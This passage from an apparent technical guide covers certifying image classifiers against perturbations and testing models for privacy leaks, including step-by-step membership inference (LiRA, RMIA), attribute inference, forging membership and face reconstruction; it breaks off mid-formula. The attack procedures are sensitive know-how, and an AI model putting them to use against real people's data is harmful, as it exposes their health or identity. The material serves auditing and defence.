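A service that needs only a label can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per picture, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate, but it abstained on 12% of unaltered pictures. Although smoothing can prevent a wrong label, an attacker can still disrupt the service by altering a picture within the certified radius so that the vote is close to even and the classifier abstains.

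### Following the whole range of inputs through a network

Other methods calculate a guarantee directly from the network's operations, without random sampling. Interval bound propagation works layer by layer, computing the lowest and highest values each neuron could take, and uses these to find a lower limit on the true class's lead. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), this technique is at the core of all recent leading methods for training certifiable networks.

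Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5, and an attacker may change each by 0.1. It has two neurons, which output 0 whenever their sum is negative:

- First neuron: x₁ + x₂
- Second neuron: x₁ − x₂
- Lead of "stop" over "speed limit": first neuron − 2 × second neuron − 0.5

Without an attack, the neurons output 1 and 0, and the lead is 0.5. Under attack, the first sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The second lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its neuron outputs between 0 and 0.2. The method combines the lowest first output with the highest second output, which gives a lead of 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1. Because this is negative, the method can't certify the label. But no permitted input produces that lead, because the first neuron outputs 0.8 only when both inputs are 0.4, and the second outputs 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4.

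Linear relaxation avoids this mistake by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. The first neuron always equals x₁ + x₂ here. The second neuron's output is flat at 0 and then rises, but in the permitted range it never exceeds the straight line 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Substituting that line for the output gives a lead of at least 2x₂ − 0.7. Since x₂ is at least 0.4, the lead is at least 0.1, which certifies the label.

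In a deep network, the gaps between the bent and straight lines add up, so linear relaxation can fail to certify a safe label. Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines whether the label is safe. It can do this by treating "neuron on" and "neuron off" as separate cases. In the example, the lead is at least 0.3 with the second neuron off and at least 0.1 with it on. But 30 uncertain neurons could give more than a billion combinations. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that complete verification of common networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case.

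α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 contest described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, combines linear relaxation with splitting into cases. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues put the limit for exact methods at about 100,000 neuron outputs. The 2025 contest set problems on CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and on one network with 138 million, though some of those problems let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers had only about 70,000 parameters and a budget of 1/255, because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. These sizes show what the contest asked tools to attempt, and a tool may run out of time on many of the problems.

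### Networks that cannot amplify a change

Certification takes much less computation if developers control the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. For ℓ2 changes, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest logits divided by √2 × L. If L is 1 and the stop sign's two highest logits are 4 and 2, the radius is 2 / √2 ≈ 1.41. Computing the radius takes one ordinary run of the network.

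An ordinary network's Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a safe upper limit, but if each of 20 layers can double a distance, that limit is about a million and the guaranteed radius is almost zero. Developers therefore build layers that can't stretch distances, for example by restricting the weights to rotations and reflections. They also have to train the network to score the correct class well above the others, or the guaranteed radius will still be tiny.

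A large lead does not by itself guarantee robustness. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 disappeared after a change of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 was certified on the same picture for changes up to 0.24. The attention layers in standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

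### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled networks with L = 1 up to two billion parameters. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each picture, and compared this with fixed noise levels. For all the smoothing results in the table, a diffusion model cleaned the copies.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy at radius 0 | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
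|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 0.5 | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ chosen per picture | 70.5% | 0.5 | 45.3% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for a larger radius | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 1 | 52.4% |
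| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ chosen per picture | 74.0% | 1 | 48.0% |

Smoothing is well ahead on ImageNet at radius 1, where Cohen and colleagues reached 37% certified accuracy in 2019. Choosing the noise level separately for each image is a compromise between accuracy at small and large radii. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 gave higher certified accuracy than this approach at every reported radius up to 1.5. Its accuracy fell to zero at radius 2 because the number of noise samples limits the radius that can be certified. Testers whose threat model has a single perturbation budget should therefore compare fixed noise levels first.

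Sun and colleagues took 14 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 picture on one RTX 4090 graphics card, using 10,000 noisy copies per picture, or 23 seconds when they also chose the noise. At 14 seconds each, the full test set of 10,000 pictures would take about 39 hours. LipNeXt needs only one run per picture, so most of its computing time goes to training. Training the largest version took the equivalent of 18 minutes per pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight H100 processors.

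*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing. The method replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation and uses that to calculate the effect of the noise. On CIFAR-10 it reports 76.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method listed. Unless a proof also limits the error of the approximation, the radius is an estimate. An improvement this large is also a reason to test the model with attacks that stay within the radius.

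The figures in the table cannot be compared with the 73.7% robust accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues' network kept on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Even a change at the ℓ2 radius of 0.42, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, shifts each colour value by just under 2 steps, whereas 8/255 allows 8 steps.

Jung and Szyller compared certified and adversarial training at the same norm and budget. At 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with linear relaxation, had 25.8% robust accuracy, apparently the certified figure. Three forms of adversarial training gave the same architecture 49% to 53% accuracy under attack. Most of this gap comes from how the certified network was trained. It classified only 35.9% of unaltered pictures correctly and about 31% under attack, so a perfect proof could have raised the 25.8% by only about 5 points.

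### What the proof leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes that its norm and radius allow. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 doesn't cover turning one pixel from black to white, let alone a sticker or a sideways shift of the whole picture. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, describes smoothing as guaranteeing robustness against additive perturbations. Researchers can certify other kinds of change if they can define a suitable distance. For text, Brau and colleagues describe a certificate that measures distance by counting edits.

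A certified prediction may also be wrong. If a classifier confidently reads an unaltered stop sign as a speed limit, the certificate guarantees the same wrong label for every nearby picture. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by checking predictions against the correct labels, which aren't available in deployment. An attacker who exceeds the budget could even search for a picture that gets the wrong label with a large certified radius.

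Errors in the software can invalidate a certificate even when the theorem is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published certifier based on Lipschitz constants. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which left the network's true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged. A bug made the certifier compute constants far smaller than the true ones. It reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the digits it had certified. Another bug made it certify any output whose logits were all equal, at any radius.

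Rounding causes further errors. Computers store most numbers to limited precision, so a result can depend on the order of operations, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A proof about exact numbers may therefore not hold for the same network on different hardware. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier that uses exact fractions and had a program check its code against a formal specification, but they acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain.

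Brau and colleagues warn about a quick method that many certifiers use to estimate how much a layer can stretch distances. The method approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too low and the certified radius too large. A tester should recompute the estimate with a method that approaches from above.

The tester should also attack certified inputs inside their radii, using the same hardware and numerical precision as the deployed system. When Jung and Szyller did this with planted examples, they found no violations in either certified defence they tested. For a smoothed classifier, a counterexample must change the majority vote, not just the label of one noisy copy. At 99.9% confidence, about 10 false certificates in 10,000 would be within the stated error rate, but many more would suggest a fault in the software.

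## Testing whether a record was in the training data

If an addiction clinic trains a model on its patients' records, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person sought treatment there, even if the record has no field for it. If a statistics office trained a model on a full national census, showing that someone's record was in the training set would reveal nothing, because the census includes everyone. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) uses both cases to argue that the harm depends on the data as well as on the attack. The hospital's risk model is like the clinic's because all its training records came from infected patients.

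Homer and colleagues developed the forerunner of these attacks in 2008. They compared how common each gene variant was in a group of genomes and in the general population. If 30% of the population carries a variant and 32% of the group does, a carrier is slightly more likely than a non-carrier to belong to the group. One variant provides almost no evidence, but the evidence from thousands adds up. A classifier's owner publishes no such statistics, so a tester has to look for signs in the classifier's outputs that it was trained on the record.

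### Loss and overfitting

The test that needs the least computation sends the record to the model once, computes the loss, and labels the record a member if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on the training set. It works best on a model that overfits, meaning that it does much better on its training records than on new ones. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, worked out how overfitting relates to the test's success. The relationship is exact for an even simpler test, which labels a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. The true-positive rate (the share of members labelled as members) then equals the training accuracy, and the false-positive rate (the share of non-members labelled as members) equals the accuracy on new records. A guesser's advantage in the coin-flip game is the difference between these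 two rates, which here is the gap in accuracy. A gap of 8 percentage points therefore gives an advantage of 0.08.

The same arithmetic shows how adversarial training can expose training records. The gap between training and test accuracy in Amini and colleagues' network was more than three times as wide under attack. A white-box tester who attacked every picture and guessed that those still classified correctly were in the training data would have an advantage of about 0.2, compared with 0.06 on unaltered pictures.

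A small gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data doesn't prove that the model is safe. Yeom and colleagues showed that someone who tampers with the training procedure can make a model reveal exactly which records it was trained on, with almost no effect on its accuracy or on the gap.

### Imitating the target

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, had already tried a more elaborate test. They trained reference models, which they called shadow models, to imitate the target. They chose each reference model's training set, so they knew which records were in it. They queried each model with its own training records and an equal number of other records, and labelled the outputs "in" or "out". They then trained a separate classifier for each of the target's classes to tell the two kinds of output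 apart, and applied these classifiers to the target's outputs.

An attacker needs suitable data to train the reference models. An attacker who has none can create it by starting from a random record, changing some of its fields, and keeping the changes whenever the target model becomes more confident in a chosen class. This took an average of 156 queries per synthetic record.

Shokri and colleagues tested models that Google's and Amazon's online services had built from 10,000 shopping records. Each record showed which of 600 products a customer had bought, and the models sorted customers into 100 shopping styles. The test used equal numbers of members and non-members. Its precision, the share of records named as members that really were in the training set, was 94% for a typical shopping style on the Google model and 74% on the Amazon model with default settings. With only synthetic records,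 overall precision on the Google model was still 90%, but the test found 53% of the members instead of 99%. On a model trained on hospital stays in Texas, precision was 66% overall and above 70% for half of the 100 medical procedures the model predicted.

Precision depended heavily on the number of classes. When Google's service sorted the same customers into only two styles, precision was 50.5%, about the same as guessing. The two confidence scores then add up to 1, so the model in effect returns a single number. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much smaller, at 1.5 points instead of 34, so the number of classes wasn't the only cause. The hospital's model also returns a single risk score, which is mildly reassuring, but a stronger test might still succeed. (Some tests need only the predicted label, as a later section explains.)

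### Why average accuracy misleads

A test that recognises 2% of members with certainty and guesses on everyone else will be right 50.5% of the time in a trial with equal numbers of members and non-members. It is certain to be right about 1% of the people in the trial, and it gets half of the other 99% right by luck. A test with a 50.5% chance of being right about each person gets the same score, but it could never support a confident claim that a particular person is a member.

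The loss threshold has the opposite fault. Carlini and colleagues measured its accuracy on their demonstration classifier at 60%. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, which the test rates as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest losses, none were. The test could reliably rule some pictures out but couldn't reliably identify members, so Carlini and colleagues count the members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less.

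A loss threshold can fail because some records are easier to classify than others. A clear photograph of a frog has a low loss whether or not the classifier trained on it, while a blurred photograph of a frog in an odd pose may have a fairly high loss even if it was in the training data. A useful test has to check whether a record's loss is lower than expected for that particular record.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

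Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, uses reference models to answer this question for each record:

1. Gather data similar to the target's training data, including the records to be tested.
2. Train many reference models, each on a random half of the data, so that about half of them train on any given record.
3. Ask every reference model for its confidence p in the record's true class, and convert it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
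4. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds for the models trained with the record, and separately for those trained without it. Each pair of numbers describes a bell curve.
5. Query the target and convert its confidence in the same way.
6. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve. Name the record as a member if this ratio exceeds a threshold chosen to keep false positives rare.

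Suppose the target gives a record a confidence of 0.98, so the log-odds are ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89. The reference models' log-odds average 4.0 when trained with the record and 1.5 when trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. The target's answer is then about 17 times as likely from a model trained on the record as from one that wasn't.

Even so, the record is probably not a member if members are rare. If 1% of the candidates are members, the odds before the test are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 17 gives odds of about 0.17 to 1, or a probability of 15%. A stricter threshold would give more certainty. If every record had these two bell curves, limiting false positives to 1 in 1,000 would require log-odds above 4.59 (a confidence of 0.99). The test would then find 28% of the members.

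The tester converts confidence scores to log-odds because the raw scores bunch up near 0 and 1 and don't form a bell curve. A bell curve lets the tester estimate the rates of events too rare to count. With 128 models trained without the record, the tester can count an answer that occurs in one model out of 128, but has to extrapolate from the curve to estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier tests on the same classifiers, using up to 256 reference models. One of the earlier tests, published by Sablayrolles and colleagues in 2019, gives each record its own loss threshold. Another, by Long and colleagues, tests only the 10% of records least like their neighbours.

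| Test | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Classifier trained on shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Loss threshold for each record | 56.3% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| Unusual records only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

If the first four tests were ranked by accuracy, the two most useful would come last. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA found 2.2% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100. It succeeded partly because it also queried mirrored and shifted copies of each picture, and the target had trained on such copies. Without them, it found 5.6% of the CIFAR-10 members at a higher false-positive rate of 0.1%.

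Training the reference models takes most of the computation, but the same models can be used to test every record. A CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so training 256 in sequence takes about 26 hours. An offline version trains only models without the tested records, which lets an attacker prepare before knowing whom to test. It estimates how often a model that wasn't trained on the record would be as confident as the target model. In the example above, 3.89 is 2.39 standard deviations above the "without" average, and a value at least that high occurs about 0.8% of the time. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the offline version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full version.

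An attacker doesn't need to copy the target model exactly. The attack worked about as well when the reference models had a similar architecture rather than the same one, and when they were trained on entirely separate data from the same source. It found fewer members when the data came from a different source.

### RMIA and InfoRMIA

RMIA (robust membership inference attack), published by Zarifzadeh and colleagues in 2024, needs far fewer reference models because it also compares the tested record with other records from the population. Suppose the target model's confidence in the tested record is 0.98 and the reference models average 0.70, a ratio of 1.40. For one population record, the figures are 0.90 and 0.88, a ratio of 1.02. The first ratio is 1.37 times the second, so the tested record passes this comparison if the tester requires a factor of at least 1.2. Its score is the share of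 population records for which it passes the comparison.

Counting in this way discards information. With 1,000 population records there are only 1,001 possible scores, and many records may tie for the highest. *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization* (Tao and Shokri, 2026) replaces the count with the average logarithm of the same comparisons, a score named InfoRMIA. When a tester examines a single model, the population records raise or lower every score by the same amount, so the ranking depends only on each record's own ratio. In the example, the logarithm of that ratio is ln(0.98 / 0.70) = 0.34.

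With four reference models on CIFAR-10 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, InfoRMIA found 5.8% of members, LiRA 0.12% and RMIA none. The zero for RMIA is probably due to ties. The area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives, a common summary measure, was 0.833 for both RMIA and InfoRMIA, so it did not show this difference. On shopping records, InfoRMIA found only 0.32% of members, LiRA 0.12% and RMIA again none.

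The comparison puts LiRA at a disadvantage, because its results deteriorate quickly with fewer than 64 reference models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports that RMIA and other newer methods do not outperform LiRA when the attacker has more than 128 reference models. A tester who can train only a few reference models should therefore use InfoRMIA, and one who can train hundreds should also run LiRA. Tao and Shokri also apply InfoRMIA to language models, which a later section covers.

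An auditor with white-box access can also use *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026), which starts from random noise and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same activity inside the network as the picture under test. It then passes the new image to a detector that examines gradients. The paper reports that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, this method finds more than ten times as many members as strong existing tests. In the district of 50,000 people from the first section, a test with that rate would still wrongly name about 500 people, so the result is more useful for comparing models than for identifying individuals.

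### How the target's training changes the result

Developers can make these tests much less effective without a special privacy defence. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, trained classifiers on CIFAR pictures with and without augmentation, which randomly crops, mirrors or otherwise alters the training pictures. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 19.56% of the members when the classifier was trained without augmentation, and 0.18% when it was trained with every technique combined. Test accuracy also improved, from 76.6% to 89.2%.

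Augmentation alone probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Carlini and colleagues' classifier was also trained with augmentation and was more accurate on test pictures, yet LiRA found 8.4% of its members. That classifier reached 100% accuracy on its training set, whereas Rahmani and colleagues' best-protected classifier reached 94.9%, so how closely a model fits its training data may matter as much as augmentation. Fit isn't a reliable guide to vulnerability either, because Carlini and colleagues found two models with the same gap between training and test accuracy, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as the other.

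Jebreel and Sánchez suggest using the ratio of test loss to training loss as a quick warning sign, since it was strongly related to LiRA's success and can be computed without running an attack. The ratio is more sensitive than the accuracy gap. For example, if a model classifies every training and test record correctly but has an average loss of 0.01 on the training records and 0.10 on the test records, the accuracy gap is zero and the loss ratio is 10.

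### Is the practical threat overstated?

Jebreel and colleagues think researchers have greatly exaggerated the danger. They reviewed 13 attacks on 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and asked whether each attack was reliable, feasible to run, and aimed at a model that someone might deploy. They counted an attack as reliable if its precision was at least 95% when 10% of the candidates were members, and 16 combinations met that standard. They counted a model as overfitted if its training accuracy was more than 10 percentage points above its test accuracy, and 27 of the 37 models with known accuracies were overfitted. No attack met all the conditions.

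Their point about rare members is sound, as the 15% in the example shows. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA's true-positive rate of 8.4% on CIFAR-10 gives a precision of 90% if one candidate in ten is a member, but only 46% if one in a hundred is. A real attacker also has to choose the threshold without knowing the target's members. When Jebreel and Sánchez set it from the reference models, the false-positive rate differed from the intended one and precision often dropped substantially. When they repeated the training, the records flagged at very low false-positive rates also changed a great deal. This makes it hard to choose a few records for special protection, though an attacker only needs to be right about the one model in use.

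Two of the review's other conditions are less convincing. Jebreel and colleagues rate any attack that needs two or more extra models as high-cost, and call LiRA unaffordable in most realistic scenarios. An insurer or a journalist with a strong interest in the answer could afford a day of computing, and the hospital's model is probably no larger than a CIFAR-10 classifier.

The review also argues that membership can disclose a confidential attribute with certainty only if the training data covers the whole population, because otherwise the matching record might belong to someone else, and that membership is no secret if the data does cover everybody. Uncertainty about the match protects someone if the attacker knows only their age, sex and postcode, but it offers much less protection to a patient whose full set of blood results the attacker has, since few other people would share them. Presence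 in an addiction clinic's records can also be revealing even if the clinic doesn't treat every addict in the country, and the review lists addiction treatment among the cases where membership alone can violate privacy.

The main reply to the review is that a few unusual records face most of the risk, so averages over all records understate it. Carlini and colleagues had already published evidence for this in 2021. They added 1,000 unusual pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and measured how far apart the two bell curves were for each picture. The curves almost coincided for ordinary pictures, were further apart for correctly labelled pictures from another collection, and were much further apart for pictures with random wrong labels.

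Suppose reference models trained without the record of the ninety-year-old patient from the first section give her true outcome average log-odds of −2, a confidence of 0.12, again with a standard deviation of 1. The target model's confidence of 0.98, or log-odds of about 3.9, would then be nearly six standard deviations above that average, which is very strong evidence that her record was in the training data, even if members are rare.

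The results at very strict thresholds support this reply. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the attack found 2.2% of CIFAR-10's 25,000 members, or about 550 pictures, with less than one expected mistake among 25,000 non-members. However, the most exposed pictures in the experiment had deliberately wrong labels, so it shows why outliers are vulnerable but not how many real patients are. The hospital should therefore run LiRA on its own model, with its most unusual patients as a separate group. The two sides are closer on remedies than on the size of the threat, since Jebreel and colleagues also suggest replacing outlying values with synthetic ones where the data is sensitive. A later section covers differential privacy, which provably limits the success of all these tests.

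### Non-members that pass as members

These tests assume that nobody has tampered with the record. In *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed that a small perturbation can make a picture that was never in the training set look like a member. They ran a version of projected gradient descent in reverse, changing the pixels to lower the loss on the correct label. This makes the classifier unusually confident, which is a sign of membership in the loss threshold, LiRA and RMIA tests.

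In one comparison on CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 4/255, an altered non-member got a higher membership score than a genuine member about 94.5% of the time. On CIFAR-100 the figure was 61%. Someone could use this method to fabricate evidence that a company trained on their photographs.

Gao and colleagues found that the altered pictures usually have smaller gradients than genuine members, because the search moves them to where the loss is nearly flat. They reduce a picture's membership score when its gradient is small, which makes the tests considerably harder to fool. They argue that a forger who knows about this check can't easily avoid it, but designers' own evaluations of defences against altered inputs have often proved wrong. An auditor can also require original files dated from before the model's release, since a forger needs access to the model, or at least to a good surrogate,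 to compute the change.

### Judging whether a model is anonymous

Membership tests also have a legal use in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, whether information is anonymous depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, given the cost, time and available technology.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, applied this principle to AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The Board said that authorities should decide case by case whether a trained model is anonymous, rejecting the view that it always is. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, either directly from the model or through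 queries. The Board lists tests of the model's resistance to membership inference, along with attribute inference, reconstruction and other attacks, among the evidence that authorities may consider, but it sets no pass mark.

Jebreel and colleagues want regulators to consider relaxing their requirements, and Recital 26 allows for their argument about cost. But the Board's criterion concerns personal data about individuals, so an average attack accuracy near 50% is poor evidence of anonymity. A developer would have a better case if it reported LiRA's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower, with separate results for the most unusual records. It would also report the number of reference models and the assumed share of members among the candidates.

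## Inferring hidden attributes and reconstructing training data

Membership tests need the whole record. In attribute inference, an attacker who has only part of a record uses the model to guess a missing field. If the model recognises faces, an attacker who has only a person's label can try to recover the face.

### Guessing a missing field

Suppose an attacker knows every input to the hospital's model for a patient except her alcohol use, which the records list as none, moderate or heavy. The attacker also knows that she had complications.

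1. Fix the known fields.
2. Fill in each possible value of the unknown field in turn, and query the model.
3. Note the score the model gives to the outcome she actually had.
4. Multiply each score by the share of patients with that value.
5. Divide each product by their total to get a probability, and choose the highest.

| Alcohol use | Score for complications | Share of all patients | Product | Probability |
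|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 60% | 0.18 | 47% |
| Moderate | 0.40 | 30% | 0.12 | 32% |
| Heavy | 0.80 | 10% | 0.08 | 21% |

Heavy drinking fits her complications best, but it is rare, so "none" is still the best guess. The attacker can improve the guess by using drinking rates among similar patients. Suppose her liver tests are abnormal, and 35% of patients with such results drink heavily, 30% moderately and 35% not at all. The same calculation then puts the probability of heavy drinking at 55%. The liver tests alone raised it from 10% to 35%, and the model raised it from 35% to 55%. Even that second increase may not come from her own record, since the attacker might also learn from a medical textbook that heavy drinkers have more complications.

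In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) tried this kind of attack on a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. The researchers fitted a linear model to 2,644 patients from an international collection and kept 853 others for comparison. Their attacker knows a patient's stable dose and some background, such as age, height and race, and tries to infer the patient's variant of one gene.

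The attacker lists every combination of values for the unknown fields and computes the dose the model would recommend for each. The attacker then gives more weight to combinations whose values are common and whose computed dose is close to the real one. If a patient takes 35 mg a week and the model recommends 34 mg for one variant and 21 mg for another, the first gets much more weight.

Always guessing the most common of VKORC1's three variant combinations is right 36% of the time, while the attack was right up to 58% of the time. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than always guessing the most common combination, which is right 75% of the time. The attack was more accurate for patients in the training set than for other patients, but only by 3 percentage points for VKORC1 and 1.5 for CYP2C9. Most of the 22-point gain on VKORC1 therefore didn't depend on the patient's record being in the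 training data.

### What anyone could have predicted

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) challenged this whole line of research. Imputation means filling in a missing value from the known ones. They argued that a model hasn't leaked anything useful if an attacker could have filled in the field just as well without it. In three of their four tests, always guessing the most common value beat two published attacks, including the one in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022).

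The objection suggests two comparisons that a tester should make:

- Compare the attack with a predictor that never saw the model or the record. Train it on records the attacker could plausibly obtain, leaving out the people under attack, and give it all the known fields. These should include the outcome, or the attack might win only because it has an extra clue. Any remaining advantage comes from access to the model.
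- Compare people in the training set with similar people outside it, using the same attack on both. Any difference comes from the inclusion of their records.

Jayaraman and Evans made the first comparison on two large datasets. One had 925,128 hospital stays in Texas, and the model learned to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. From 10,000 patients in the training set, each attack selected the 100 it ranked as most likely to be Hispanic. Random guessing would be right about 28% of the time, because that was the share of Hispanic patients. The table shows the percentage of each method's 100 selections that were correct, depending on how many similar records the attacker already had.

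| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population prediction, no model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box attack alone | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Black-box attack with population prediction | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack alone | 49% | 52% | 47% |
| White-box attack with population prediction | 64% | 51% | 50% |

The black-box attack alone was no better than guessing, and combining it with population prediction gave gains mostly within the margin of error. The white-box attack uses records whose ethnicity the attacker knows to find the ten neurons whose activity best tracks ethnicity, then averages those neurons' activity for each candidate. It added something to population prediction when the attacker had few records, but almost nothing when the attacker had 5,000.

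The second dataset came from the US census, and the goal of the attacks was to identify Asian people, who made up about 6% of the records. With 500 records, the white-box attack was right 82% of the time and population prediction 25%. This gap probably overstates how much the model leaked, because population prediction was right 55% of the time with 50 records, and a predictor that gets worse with ten times as much data is probably badly fitted.

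Some patients were exposed only through the model. In the Texas data, with 5,000 records, the population predictor classified an average of 76 patients per run as non-Hispanic while the white-box attack strongly indicated that they were Hispanic, and 39 of them were Hispanic. Jayaraman and Evans removed those 39 from the training set and retrained the model. About 23 were still exposed, and about 11 other patients became exposed. This suggests that the model had mostly learned patterns in the population, which it would apply to anyone, whether or not they were in the training set. The other 16 may have been protected by the removal, or their results may have changed by chance. Retraining without removing anyone would help distinguish these explanations.

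The two comparisons explain an apparent disagreement in the literature. Jayaraman and Evans report that *On the (in)feasibility of attribute inference attacks on machine learning models*, by Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, concluded that attribute inference fails when membership inference fails. That conclusion is plausible if success means guessing better about members than about non-members, but it doesn't rule out an attack that uses the model to guess equally well about both.

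Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a privacy violation. Suri and Evans (2022), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, note that it is hard to separate from the purpose of statistical learning, which is to capture facts about a population. A patient is harmed if her employer learns that she drinks heavily, whether the leak comes from her own record or from patterns in the population, but the remedy differs. She can prevent the first kind of leak by withholding her record, but only the hospital can reduce the risk of the second, for example by keeping the model's parameters private. Mehnaz and colleagues found that some groups, such as those defined by gender or race, could be more vulnerable than others, so a tester should report results by group as well as overall.

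### Traits guessed from text

Language models can guess personal facts about people whose data they weren't trained on. Staab and colleagues drew attention to this in 2023. The attacker pastes in someone's posts and asks the model to guess the writer's age, location or occupation. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the writer complains about paying 28 for karak (a spiced tea) and snacks, mentions a crowded mall before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), and remembers watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. A reader who knows the region could guess that the writer lives in Qatar, is about 30 and is probably Muslim.

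The model needs general knowledge about tea and prayer times, but it doesn't need to have seen this author, so removing a person's posts from the training data would give no protection. Makhlouf and colleagues tested ten open models on 525 synthetic conversations. The conversations' authors were invented, so the models couldn't have succeeded by memorising facts about real people. Larger models were usually more accurate than smaller ones in the same family, but this pattern didn't hold across families. Gemma-4-12B, for example, beat the larger Qwen3-14B. That result needs some caution because the researchers also used Gemma-4-12B to grade the free-text answers, including its own. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show what the leading models can do.

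This risk is better assessed by comparing the model with a person who reads the same posts, since the model's main advantage may be speed. A membership test is not suited to assessing this risk.

### Reconstructing a face

Fredrikson and colleagues called their warfarin attack "model inversion", but the term now usually means reconstructing a whole input, such as a picture. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart did this with face-recognition models, which have one class for each person. The attacker chooses a class and adjusts the pixels of an image to raise the model's score for that class. This is the same calculation as a targeted adversarial attack, but without a perturbation budget or a starting photograph.

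On a deep network, this search can end in a pattern that the model scores very highly but that looks like noise to a person. Newer attacks avoid this by searching only among realistic faces. The attacker takes a generative model G, trained on other people's photographs, which turns a list of numbers z into a face. The attacker then looks for the z that minimises

L(T(G(z)), c)

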